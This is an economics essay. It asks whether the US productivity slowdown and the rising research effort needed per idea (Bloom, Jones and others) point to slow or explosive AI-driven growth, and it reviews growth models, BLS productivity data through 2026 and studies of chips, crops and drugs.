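# The productivity slowdown and the rising cost of new ideas as evidence about AI-driven growth

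## How economists connect research to growth

Long-run economic growth in rich countries comes mainly from better technology, which comes largely from research. People arguing about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite two findings about this process: productivity growth in rich countries has been slow for most of the last fifty years, and it takes ever more research effort to keep technology advancing at the same rate. Some see these findings as reasons to expect modest technological progress even with AI, because AI will face the same shrinking supply of easy discoveries as human researchers. Others argue that growth slowed because human research effort could not keep up with the rising difficulty of making discoveries, so AI systems that do research could speed growth up again.

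It is odd for one body of evidence to serve both conclusions. The reason lies in an equation that both sides can accept.

### Productivity, technology and demand

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose about tenfold in the United States over the century before *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) set out the growth model discussed below. An hour of work can yield more because the worker has more machines, or because people have found better ways to use the machines and materials they already had. Economists try to isolate the second source with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that remains after they account for growth in labour and capital.

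The method goes back to Robert Solow in the 1950s. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of growth theory for the Roots of Progress website, describes his calculation for the United States between 1909 and 1949. Output per worker more than doubled, while capital per worker rose by only about 30%. Solow attributed 87.5% of the gain to technical factors and 12.5% to capital. The result surprised his contemporaries, who had mostly thought growth came from accumulating capital.

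Economists usually use TFP as a proxy for technology, but TFP is a residual, so it also reflects other factors. For example, TFP fell for two decades in Italy and Spain. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that these countries clearly did not lose ideas, and suggests that labour and capital moved into less productive uses.

Secular stagnation, in the strict sense, is a problem of demand in which a lasting shortfall of spending, with very low interest rates, leaves existing capacity idle. Writers often also use the term for slow technological progress, which is a problem of supply. For example, the blog True Economics (2017) took evidence of falling research productivity to confirm "the supply side of the secular stagnation thesis".

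### Why ideas differ from other inputs

A firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but somebody has to write a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it at the same time. Economists call goods like the program nonrival, meaning that one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's. Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, whereas copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

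Romer illustrates the consequence with a maker of hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and produces 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time, and the extra hours had produced a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original storage capacity, so doubling every input, including research, would more than double output.

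This property, increasing returns to scale, makes lasting growth in living standards possible. Adding more machines per worker brings diminishing returns, and eventually maintenance uses up the gain. Ideas, unlike machines, do not have to be divided among workers. Jones argues that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per person, so each new idea can raise everyone's income at once.

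### The idea production function

Economists still need an account of where the ideas come from. The standard one is the idea production function, which says how fast technology improves, given research effort and the technology already reached. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it in this form:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ measures how productive a researcher is initially.

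The exponent λ, called the duplication parameter, is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when research effort at a given time rises by one percent. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is ¾, they make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

The difficulty parameter, β, is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a growth rate:

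growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Research productivity is this growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, and β is the percentage by which it falls when technology improves by one percent and the number of researchers stays the same. When λ is below one, adding researchers also lowers research productivity. With β at 3.1, each researcher contributes between an eighth and a ninth as much to the growth rate after technology doubles. Some papers write φ for 1 − β.

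The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" therefore refers only to percentage improvements. A laboratory that adds ten kilometres to a car's range every year counts as less and less productive, because ten kilometres is a smaller percentage of the range each time. If β lies between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help researchers make new ones, but not enough to keep the percentage gains coming at the same rate. If β is exactly 1, each researcher adds a fixed amount to A however advanced technology already is. Above 1, even that fixed amount gets harder to add. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) concede that in some ways their title, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, would have been better as a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

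To measure L, Bloom and his co-authors divide research spending by the going wage for highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. "Research effort" usually means this "effective" number of researchers. Whose researchers to count also matters, because a country like Luxembourg grows partly through ideas invented elsewhere. Jones warns against applying the equation to single countries without allowing for ideas from abroad.

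### From Romer to Jones

Romer's 1990 model sets β to zero and λ to one, which makes the growth rate proportional to the amount of research. Romer measures research by the human capital devoted to it, roughly the education and experience of the people doing it, but the logic is the same with a head count. A constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate for ever, and doubling the number doubles that rate. A government could therefore permanently raise the growth rate by permanently subsidising research.

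The justification is that knowledge accumulates. An engineer today has the same years of schooling as an engineer a century ago but gets more done, because she can draw on what others have worked out since. Romer wrote that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the equation's form partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He said that whether they were diminishing was an empirical question that this kind of theory could not settle.

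Jones (1995) found that Romer's model was inconsistent with the record of the industrialised countries. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development grew from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million by 1987. Under Romer's equation, the growth rate should have risen about fivefold, but no such increase occurred. Jones kept the rest of Romer's framework but let β rise above zero. Models of this kind are called semi-endogenous growth models.

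Several economists in the late 1990s proposed another repair, which kept β at zero but applied it to each product separately. They suggested that as the economy grows, the number of products grows too, so the extra researchers spread out over more products and the effort devoted to each stays about the same. On this account, national totals are little help in judging whether research is getting harder. Only studies of single products and technologies can distinguish the two accounts, so Bloom and his co-authors looked for such cases.

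### The long-run growth formula

What does a β above zero imply for growth in the long run? Suppose technology grows at a constant rate. Then the right-hand side of the growth-rate equation must be constant too, and so the upward pull of more researchers has to cancel exactly the downward pull of rising difficulty. Researchers add λ times their own growth rate, and difficulty subtracts β times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives:

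long-run growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of researchers ÷ β

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives β = 3.1 for the United States from 1930 to 2015, a figure taken from the work of Bloom and his co-authors. With that value and λ = 1, if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 1 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.3% a year. At that rate, it would take more than two centuries to double. To keep technology growing at 1% a year, the number of researchers would have to grow by 3.1% a year, or double roughly every 22 years. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of technology gradually falls towards zero, though technology keeps improving.

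The long-run result depends only on the ratio of λ to β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that when Bloom and his co-authors assume a λ of ¾, their estimate of β drops from 3.1 to 2.4, since duplication now accounts for part of the fall in research productivity. The formula still gives about 0.3% a year. The separate values matter much more for a sudden surge in research. Ten times as many researchers would at first raise the growth rate tenfold if λ is 1, but less than sixfold if it is ¾.

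Policy has quite different effects here than in Romer's model. Suppose a country permanently doubles the share of its people who do research. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, growth doubles at first and then falls back to its old rate, leaving technology about 25% above its original path. The time this takes depends heavily on β. In Jones's example, technology is growing at 2% a year but its long-run rate is 1%. Growth falls halfway to the long-run rate in 14 years if β is 3, in 41 years if β is 1, and in 203 years if β is 0.2. For a technology with a low β, the long run may therefore be further away than any forecast covers.

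American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, much faster than population growth alone would produce under the formula. In a rough accounting, Jones attributes 0.5 percentage points of this to rising education, 0.2 to a larger share of the population in work and 0.3 to a better allocation of talent and other resources. He attributes another 0.7 points to the growing share of people who do research, and only the remaining 0.3 to population growth.

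The split between the last two is shaky because Jones assumes the strength of the link between researchers and ideas (one third, close to 1 ÷ 3.1) instead of measuring it here. Even if the estimates are off by a fair amount, I think most economists in this tradition would agree that everything on the list except population growth has a ceiling. Years of schooling have already levelled off among young Americans, and the share of people in research cannot pass 100%.

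Better training can't easily substitute for more researchers either. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, someone with twenty years of it is much more productive than someone with none, but the next generation, with the same twenty years, is no more productive than the last. This is the most formal version of the slow-growth reading, and it holds as long as researchers are human. Jones himself lists AI that augments or replaces human researchers among the forces that could raise growth.

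### Slower than exponential, exponential and explosive

In this literature, explosive growth means growth whose rate keeps rising. In the table, the number of researchers is constant and only β varies. Technology starts at 1 in each case and initially grows at 2% a year. Each cell gives the level of technology, with the growth rate at that moment in brackets.

| Year | Slower than exponential (β = 3.1) | Exponential (β = 0) | Explosive (β = −1) |
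|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (2.0%) | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| 20 | 1.30 (0.9%) | 1.49 (2%) | 1.67 (3.3%) |
| 40 | 1.50 (0.6%) | 2.23 (2%) | 5.00 (10%) |
| 45 | 1.54 (0.5%) | 2.46 (2%) | 10.00 (20%) |
| 49 | 1.57 (0.5%) | 2.66 (2%) | 50.00 (100%) |
| 50 | 1.58 (0.5%) | 2.72 (2%) | infinite |

The three paths stay fairly close for the first twenty years. In the last column, research gets easier as technology improves, so each doubling of technology also doubles its growth rate. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into fifty years.

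No economy will reach infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes otherwise. He treats the infinite value as a sign that something missing from the equation must become important before that date. Such a model can still describe a period of history well, much as an exponential curve describes the early spread of an epidemic. Ord also shows that growth can be explosive without ever reaching an infinite value. If the rate of change of technology (A) is proportional to A × log(A), technology eventually grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

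A β of −1 is only an illustration, and the estimate for the American economy is well above zero. The table also holds L constant, but explosive growth can come from L. If better technology brings more researchers, who then improve it further, growth can accelerate even though each idea is harder to find than the last. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model of very long-run history, technology supports a larger population, which produces more technology. According to *Draft for comment*, models of this kind fit the record fairly well until about the 1960s, but not afterwards. Under the restart reading, AI could restore this feedback loop, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that semi-endogenous models generally produce explosive growth once an economy can add to its labour by reinvesting its output.

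## What the national productivity figures show

American productivity has grown fast in two stretches since the Second World War, from the late 1940s to 1973 and from the mid-1990s to about 2004. It grew slowly in the two decades between them and again from 2005 to 2019. Since then it has grown at about its long-run average.

### Growth by period

The table uses *Figure 2. Contributions to labor productivity growth* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the official US series. BLS divides labour productivity growth in private business outside farming into three parts: the contribution of more capital per worker, the contribution of a more skilled and experienced workforce, and the remainder. The remainder is TFP, which BLS calls multifactor productivity. All figures are in percent a year, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

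| Period | TFP | From capital per hour | From workforce skills | Labour productivity (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1960–73 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 1973–81 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1981–97 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 2005–18 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Output per hour doubles in about 21 years at 3.3% annual growth and in about 50 years at 1.4%. Most of the swings in labour productivity growth come from total factor productivity (TFP). After 1973, labour productivity growth fell by 1.9 percentage points and TFP growth by 2.0, while firms kept adding capital at about the same pace. After 2005, slower TFP growth accounted for 1.3 points of the fall in labour productivity growth, and weaker investment accounted for 0.6.

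Economists usually date the breaks in productivity growth to 1995 and 2004. Labor productivity growth averaged 2.9% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.4% from 2005 to 2018, based on the annual rates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Figure 1. Labor productivity growth*.

US output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the last business-cycle peak in late 2019, against 1.5% in the cycle from 2007 to 2019, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures of 5 November 2026 reported in the Tribune (2026). It rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and by 2.1% over the previous twelve months. The average since 1947 is 2.1%, according to the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The United States has therefore recovered its normal rate of productivity growth, but it is still well short of the rate of 1995 to 2004.

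These recent figures change a good deal as data are revised and added. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, points out that statisticians calculate output per hour from separate series for spending and income, prices, and hours worked, all of which are subject to errors and revisions. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing the output estimates. Together with a new quarter of data, this raised estimated productivity growth in the current cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%.

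The productivity figure of 3.6% will probably change again, because it predates the Commerce Department's 25 November revision of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because BLS had revised software prices. If statisticians lower their estimate of software prices, the same spending counts as more output, so the size of any pickup that people credit to AI depends partly on the price index used.

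### Weak demand

Alvin Hansen offered an explanation for slow growth in his 1938 presidential address to the American Economic Association, where he introduced the term "secular stagnation". He argued that investment had depended on population growth, new territory and new inventions. With the frontier closed and births falling, he expected businesses to invest less than households wanted to save, and unemployment to persist. His prediction did not come true, because war spending and the baby boom soon followed.

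Larry Summers revived the idea in 2013, when interest rates were near zero and the recovery from the financial crisis was slow. He suggested that the interest rate needed for full employment might have fallen to 2% or 3% below zero, a level central banks could not easily reach. Even the housing bubble before 2008 had not overheated the economy.

Weak demand can slow productivity growth because firms that cannot sell more will put off buying equipment and may cut research. In the idea production function, a cut in research lowers L, the number of researchers. It does not change the difficulty parameter β, and each remaining researcher is at least as productive as before. Summers's explanation of the 2010s, even if correct, therefore doesn't show whether ideas are getting harder to find.

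Weak demand alone also does not explain the timing very well. Productivity growth had already dropped to 1.1% in 2006, before the crisis. In the 1970s, TFP stalled while inflation was high, the reverse of what Hansen and Summers described.

The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) summarises research that makes a narrower version of the argument, blaming the slow growth of 2010 to 2019 on "excess layoffs" by firms that panicked in the recession. Such layoffs raise output per hour at first and lower it when firms hire again. The annual BLS figures fit this, with growth of 3.6% in 2009 and 3.4% in 2010, then an average of 0.8% from 2011 to 2018. But the average from 2009 to 2018 is still 1.4%, the same as for the whole period after 2004. Layoffs can therefore explain the timing of the slow growth within the decade, but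 not the low average.

AI can also raise GDP by adding to demand. Mint reported in October 2025 that Nathan Sheets of Citigroup thought AI had raised GDP so far through investment spending and not through higher productivity. That spending has since grown. The Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reported that business spending on equipment was rising at an annual rate of 21.8% and that economists expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates. An economy in that state does not suffer from secular stagnation, but a boom in data centre construction could end stagnation without making research any more productive.

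### Exhausted inventions, ageing and services

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, attributes the slowdown to technology itself. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) and *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he traces most of the twentieth century's growth to inventions of the late nineteenth century, especially electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water. Many of the gains could happen only once. After a household gets running water, a better tap adds little. Passenger travel sped up as the horse gave way, eventually, to the jet airliner, but it stopped getting faster around 1958.

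In Gordon's figures, total factor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.6% a year from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet raised growth to 1.0% a year for a decade, before it fell to 0.4%.

Gordon adds several "headwinds", among them an ageing population, stalled progress in schooling, inequality and debt. Most of these hold down a typical household's income but have little direct effect on output per hour. He expected output per hour to grow by about 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040.

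This explanation is the most favourable to the slow-growth reading, but a history of past inventions cannot rule out another one as important as electricity. TFP figures alone also cannot show whether good inventions ran out or too few people were looking for them.

Tyler Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) makes a broadly similar argument. Cowen argued that the United States had used up its "low-hanging fruit", by which he meant free land, bright children with little schooling, and technological breakthroughs. Only the breakthroughs have much to do with how hard research is. For example, a country can move a generation from leaving school at fourteen to attending university only once, even if discoveries remain easy to make.

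Dietrich Vollrath's *Fully Grown* (2020) gives technology a small role in the slowdown. Growth in US income per person fell from about 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century to about 1% in the years after 2000. Vollrath attributes about two thirds of the fall to slower growth in human capital per person, as families became smaller, the population aged and schooling levelled off. He attributes another 0.2 percentage points or so to the shift of spending towards services, where productivity tends to rise slowly. He regards both as results of success, because people chose to have smaller families, and goods became so cheap that households could spend more on services.

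His explanation works better for income per person than for output per hour. When more people retire, income per person falls, but an hour of work may yield as much as before. In the BLS table, improvements in the workforce added 0.3 points a year to labour productivity growth after 2005, slightly more than during the postwar boom, so something else must explain the slowdown in output per hour.

Still, if Vollrath is even partly right, some of the slowdown is not evidence about future discoveries. AI that did the work of retired people or raised productivity in services would help offset the causes he identifies, even if it found no new ideas.

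### How much past growth was temporary

Charles Jones's growth accounting also attributes much of growth to schooling, but it connects the national figures to the supply of researchers. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) attributes about 80% of the growth in US output per hour between 1950 and 1993 to rising schooling and a growing share of workers doing research. Population growth, the only source of growth in his model that can continue indefinitely, explains most of the rest.

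The method starts from the long-run formula, in which technology grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of research effort. Research effort grows because the population grows and because a larger share of people do research, and the calculation separates these two causes. It also includes schooling directly, because more educated workers produce more per hour.

In Jones's update, sources with a ceiling account for about 85% of growth. Schooling is already close to its ceiling, but research intensity is not. If λ ÷ β is one third, the share of workers in research must rise by about 2.1% a year to produce the 0.7 points of growth that Jones credits to research intensity. Starting from 1%, the share could rise at that rate for more than two centuries before every worker was a researcher, although a country would presumably run out of suitable people long before then.

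The contribution of schooling is also uncertain. Jones puts it at 0.5 points a year, while BLS attributes an average of 0.2 points a year to all changes in workforce skills between 1948 and 2018. The estimates differ partly because BLS multiplies the improvement in skills by labour's share of income. Jones gives it full weight, since a more skilled workforce also attracts more capital.

If Jones is broadly right, postwar growth was faster than the underlying process could sustain, so some slowdown was coming even if β never changed. The pattern that both readings start from could then occur without a sudden loss of inventiveness. But the sources of growth he identifies all change slowly, so they cannot explain why TFP growth fell from 2.0% to zero after 1973, or why it recovered in the 1990s and fell again within a decade.

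### Mismeasurement and the productivity J-curve

Productivity may have grown faster than the statistics show, because many digital services are free to users and GDP values goods and services mostly at their prices. This would explain the slowdown only if the error grew after 2004, since an error of constant size would not change growth rates.

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago tested whether mismeasurement could explain the slowdown. He calculated that the US economy would have produced at least $3 trillion more a year by the mid-2010s if productivity growth had not slowed. Existing estimates of the value users got from internet-based technologies, beyond what they paid for them, were far smaller. Productivity growth also slowed in dozens of countries, and it did not slow more in those that used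 or made more digital technology.

Syverson then looked at the industries that produce digital goods and services. Their true growth would have to be several times the official figure to account for even a modest share of the missing output. He also checked whether national income exceeded measured output, as it might if firms paid people to make products and then gave those products away. It did, but the gap opened before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits, not wages. Syverson's evidence makes it hard to blame mismeasurement for most of the slowdown, though official statistics surely miss some benefits of digital technology.

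Syverson himself, with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, has proposed that new general-purpose technologies such as electricity, computers and AI create a different measurement problem. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) argues that firms must redesign their work, retrain staff and write new software before they benefit from such a technology. National accounts miss much of this investment.

Suppose a firm takes 10 of its 100 workers off their usual jobs to reorganise it around AI. Sales fall by about 10%, so measured productivity falls too, even though the 10 workers are creating something valuable. Later, with all 100 back in their usual jobs, the firm sells 20% more than it did originally, and measured productivity is up by a third from its low point. That rise overstates the true gain, whereas the earlier figure understated it. On a chart, the dip and recovery look like the letter J.

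This has some historical support. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* describes how factories took decades to benefit from electricity because they had to change their layout, and cites evidence of a J-shape in manufacturing firms after they adopt new technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US TFP in 2017 would be about 16% higher than the official level if it counted the hidden investment around computer hardware and software. That does not by itself remove the slowdown, because to do so the gap would need to have widened much faster after 2004 than before.

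The J-curve explains why useful AI might fail to raise measured productivity for some years. It is hard to refute with aggregate data alone, because supporters can interpret slow growth as the dip and fast growth as the recovery. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation figures in early 2026. He wrote in a note quoted by Fortune (2026) that AI might or might not have a J-curve effect. Economists would need to see the hidden investment inside firms to determine which is true. The theory concerns how a technology spreads after its invention, so it is irrelevant to what the next invention will cost.

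### Does AI explain the recent pickup?

Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the AI productivity take-off was finally visible. Fortune reported that he pointed to revised figures showing that the US economy had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from a first estimate of 584,000, while output kept growing. According to The Decoder, he estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%.

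Later data weakened this argument. By August BLS put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1%, and nonfarm business output had grown at an annual rate of only 1.3% in the fourth quarter. Productivity growth was still higher than in the 2010s, but the improvement was much smaller than it first appeared. Klein judged in August 2026 that output per hour had grown about 2% over the previous year, only slightly faster than its trend from 2004 to 2019.

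Comparing industries is a better test than looking at the national total, because AI should help most where firms use it most. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) combined quarterly productivity data for each industry with a Census Bureau survey of AI use. Productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was ten percentage points higher. They don't claim that AI caused the difference, because fast-growing industries may adopt AI sooner. Differences in adoption also account for only 19% of the variation in growth.

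Çakır Melek and Miller then asked which industries had driven the national pickup. An industry's contribution depends partly on its size, and AI use explained less than 3% of the variation in contributions. Manufacturing's contribution had risen more than the information sector's, although manufacturing used AI less. The gains were also narrow. When they added up industries from the weakest contributor to the strongest, the running total stayed below zero until they had included about 64% of the economy.

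In July 2026, the Dallas Fed found a similar link using exposure to AI, which measures how well an industry's work suits the technology. Productivity in the three sectors it singled out had grown by 3.7% a year since early 2024, against 1.7% in the rest of the economy. Exposure has an advantage over reported use because it does not depend on which firms chose to adopt AI. But many exposed industries are technology industries, which might have done well without AI. Goldman Sachs found the pickup concentrated in technology, research and consulting, and thought it "probably premature" to credit all of it to AI, according to Mint.

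The productivity pickup may also have started too early for AI to explain it. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that it began well before most firms used AI, and suggests that a shortage of workers led firms to invest in saving labour. This is investment commentary, which is weaker evidence than the industry studies, but the objection about timing is fair.

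The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares labour productivity with total factor productivity (TFP), using a measure by the bank's economist John Fernald that corrects for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The two moved together after the pandemic, but labour productivity has since grown faster. New data centres and software give workers more capital, which raises output per hour without any gain in TFP. Poleg charts Fernald's series to June 2026 in *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted* and finds no sustained acceleration.

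The San Francisco study also uses a statistical model that divides the historical data into periods of high and low growth. At the end of 2025, the model put the probability of a high-growth period at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. When the researchers gave it data only up to 1997, it produced a similar split, with a higher probability based on labour productivity than on TFP, and a boom followed. The researchers take this as a reason for cautious optimism.

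The boom of 1995 to 2000, when output grew by about 5% a year instead of its usual 3%, is only one precedent for recent productivity growth. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, CSIS, a Washington policy institute, thinks recent growth looks more like the period after 2009, when measured productivity rose because firms cut labour faster than output fell. Productivity growth then stayed above 3% for two years before falling to zero in 2011.

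The comparison with 2009 is also inexact, because hours worked in nonfarm business rose slightly in 2025 while output grew by 2.5%, so firms did not raise productivity simply by cutting back. Most of these analyses also predate the strong GDP figures for the third quarter of 2026. AI has probably contributed to productivity growth in the industries that use it heavily, but nobody has so far shown that it caused most of the national pickup.

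Andrew McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson that illustrates the limits of this evidence. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth has averaged about 2.2% for nearly seven years, so he needs only about 1% a year for the rest of the decade. A win would count against Gordon's pessimism about growth, but it could happen without any contribution from AI, because average growth since 1947 was also above 1.8%.

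Even a proven effect of AI on productivity might be temporary. Mint reported that Citigroup projected an extra 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, based on estimates of how many tasks AI could automate and how much that would save. If automation raised output per hour by 10% over a decade, growth would be about one point higher for those ten years and then return to its old rate. The view that AI will restart productivity growth depends on AI doing research and speeding up the development of new technology, which would raise national TFP only after firms had put the results to use. Either automation or AI research could produce a few years of faster growth.

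The older figures are similarly ambiguous. TFP growth of 0.4% a year could come from a few researchers working on easy problems or from many working on hard ones, and AI researchers would add far more to growth in the first case. Economists have to count researchers as well as measure growth to tell the two cases apart.

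## Studies of research effort and its results

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research effort and progress in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (first circulated in 2016 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020). The study covers the US economy as a whole, computer chips, four crops, new drugs, cancer and heart disease, and a large sample of companies. In nearly all of these, they found that research effort had grown several times over while progress had continued at about the same pace or slowed, so research productivity had fallen, usually by a lot.

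### How they count researchers

The study converts research spending into a number of researchers by dividing it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If that average is $50,000, a laboratory with a budget of $10 million counts as 200 researchers, even if it spends half the money on equipment. If the budget and the average income both double, the laboratory still counts as 200.

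Correcting the budget only for inflation would be misleading. Wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy, so a laboratory with a constant staff spends more in real terms every year. Its research would seem to get less productive even in Romer's model, where a constant number of researchers sustains growth for ever. Dividing the budget by the wage avoids this problem. It also gives less weight to less talented recruits, as long as employers pay them less.

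As more people went to university, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, the pay of a graduate of constant ability rose faster than the wage series shows, and research effort grew less than the study implies. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of the wage. They also assume that researchers do not duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). Research productivity would still fall if they halved the growth of effort to correct for duplication, which they consider an extreme correction.

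### The whole economy

For the US economy, the study measures progress by TFP growth, averaged over each decade. It bases its measure of effort on the national accounts' figure for investment in intellectual property products, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. At about that rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same pace.

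The productivity slowdown accounts for little of the fall in research productivity. If TFP growth had held steady since the 1930s, research productivity would still have fallen by a factor of 23, because it would have taken 23 times as many researchers to produce the same growth. Slower TFP growth multiplies that decline by less than two. Someone who blames the slow growth of the 2010s on weak demand or bad statistics can therefore still accept most of the decline in research productivity.

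In the 1990s, TFP growth rose by more than research effort did, so research productivity was slightly higher than in the 1980s. It then began falling again.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

The single technologies test whether the extra researchers merely spread out over more products.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. Bloom and his co-authors treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They added up research spending at 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment around the world, and found that research effort had risen 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

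The size of that fall depends on which research spending is counted. About 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. Much of its later research therefore probably had little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. Weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors reduces the fall to a factor of 8, while a broader count raises it to 26. Counting only Intel gives a factor of 347, but Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth is weak evidence about the field.

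The blog Nintil, which examined the study's data, points out that transistor counts have kept rising exponentially while other measures of chip progress, such as computations per dollar, have slowed. Research productivity would have fallen even more by those measures.

For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, progress means growth in yield per acre, which averaged about 1.5% a year after 1960. Yields roughly doubled by 2015. The narrow measure of research effort covers only plant breeding and genetic modification, while the broad measure adds crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. Between 1969 and 2009, effort on corn rose 23-fold on the narrow measure and research productivity fell by a factor of 52. On the broad measure, research productivity fell by a factor of 12. Cotton is an exception, because on the broad measure effort rose only 1.7-fold and research productivity increased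 by 1.3% a year.

Bad weather or pests could hold down crop yields without research getting any harder. However, an essay published by the OECD cites work on broader measures of American farm technology, whose growth also slowed. That work suggests that a changing climate and pests cannot easily explain the slowdown.

In medicine, the study counts drugs approved and years of life saved instead of percentage gains. Annual US approvals of new drugs showed little trend for decades while companies' research effort rose 9-fold. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but approvals then picked up, leaving the overall fall at a factor of 5 by 2014.

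For cancer and heart disease, progress means the years of life saved as death rates fall, and effort means the number of scientific publications or clinical trials about the disease. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The choice of starting year affects the size of the decline, because cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s. The measure of effort also affects it. From 1975 to 2006, research productivity for all cancers fell by a factor of 4.8 per trial but only 1.2 per publication. Publications are a rather poor measure, since scientists under pressure to publish can write more papers about the same amount of work.

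Finally, the study uses data on listed American companies to check whether the individual technologies are typical. It measures progress as growth in sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker. Among the 469 firms with sales data over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2, though it rose at about 12% of the firms.

I would put less weight on the company data than on the data for chips and crops. A firm can gain sales by buying a rival, and fast-growing young firms usually slow down as they mature, whether or not ideas are getting harder to find. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. When Bloom and his co-authors included those decades and set their growth to 1%, research productivity still fell by a factor of 7.9.

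### A fast fall does not mean a high β

The table gives the main results from the 2017 working paper. The last column is the difficulty parameter, β. The study does not calculate β for drugs because it counts them instead of measuring a growth rate.

| Field | Research effort | Research productivity | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | −5.1% | 3.4 |
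| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, narrow measure, 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Wheat, narrow measure, 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down 12-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Cotton, narrow measure, 1969–2009 | up 11-fold | down 4-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton, broad measure, 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold | −3.5% | – |
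| Firms' sales, three decades | up 4-fold | down 9-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |

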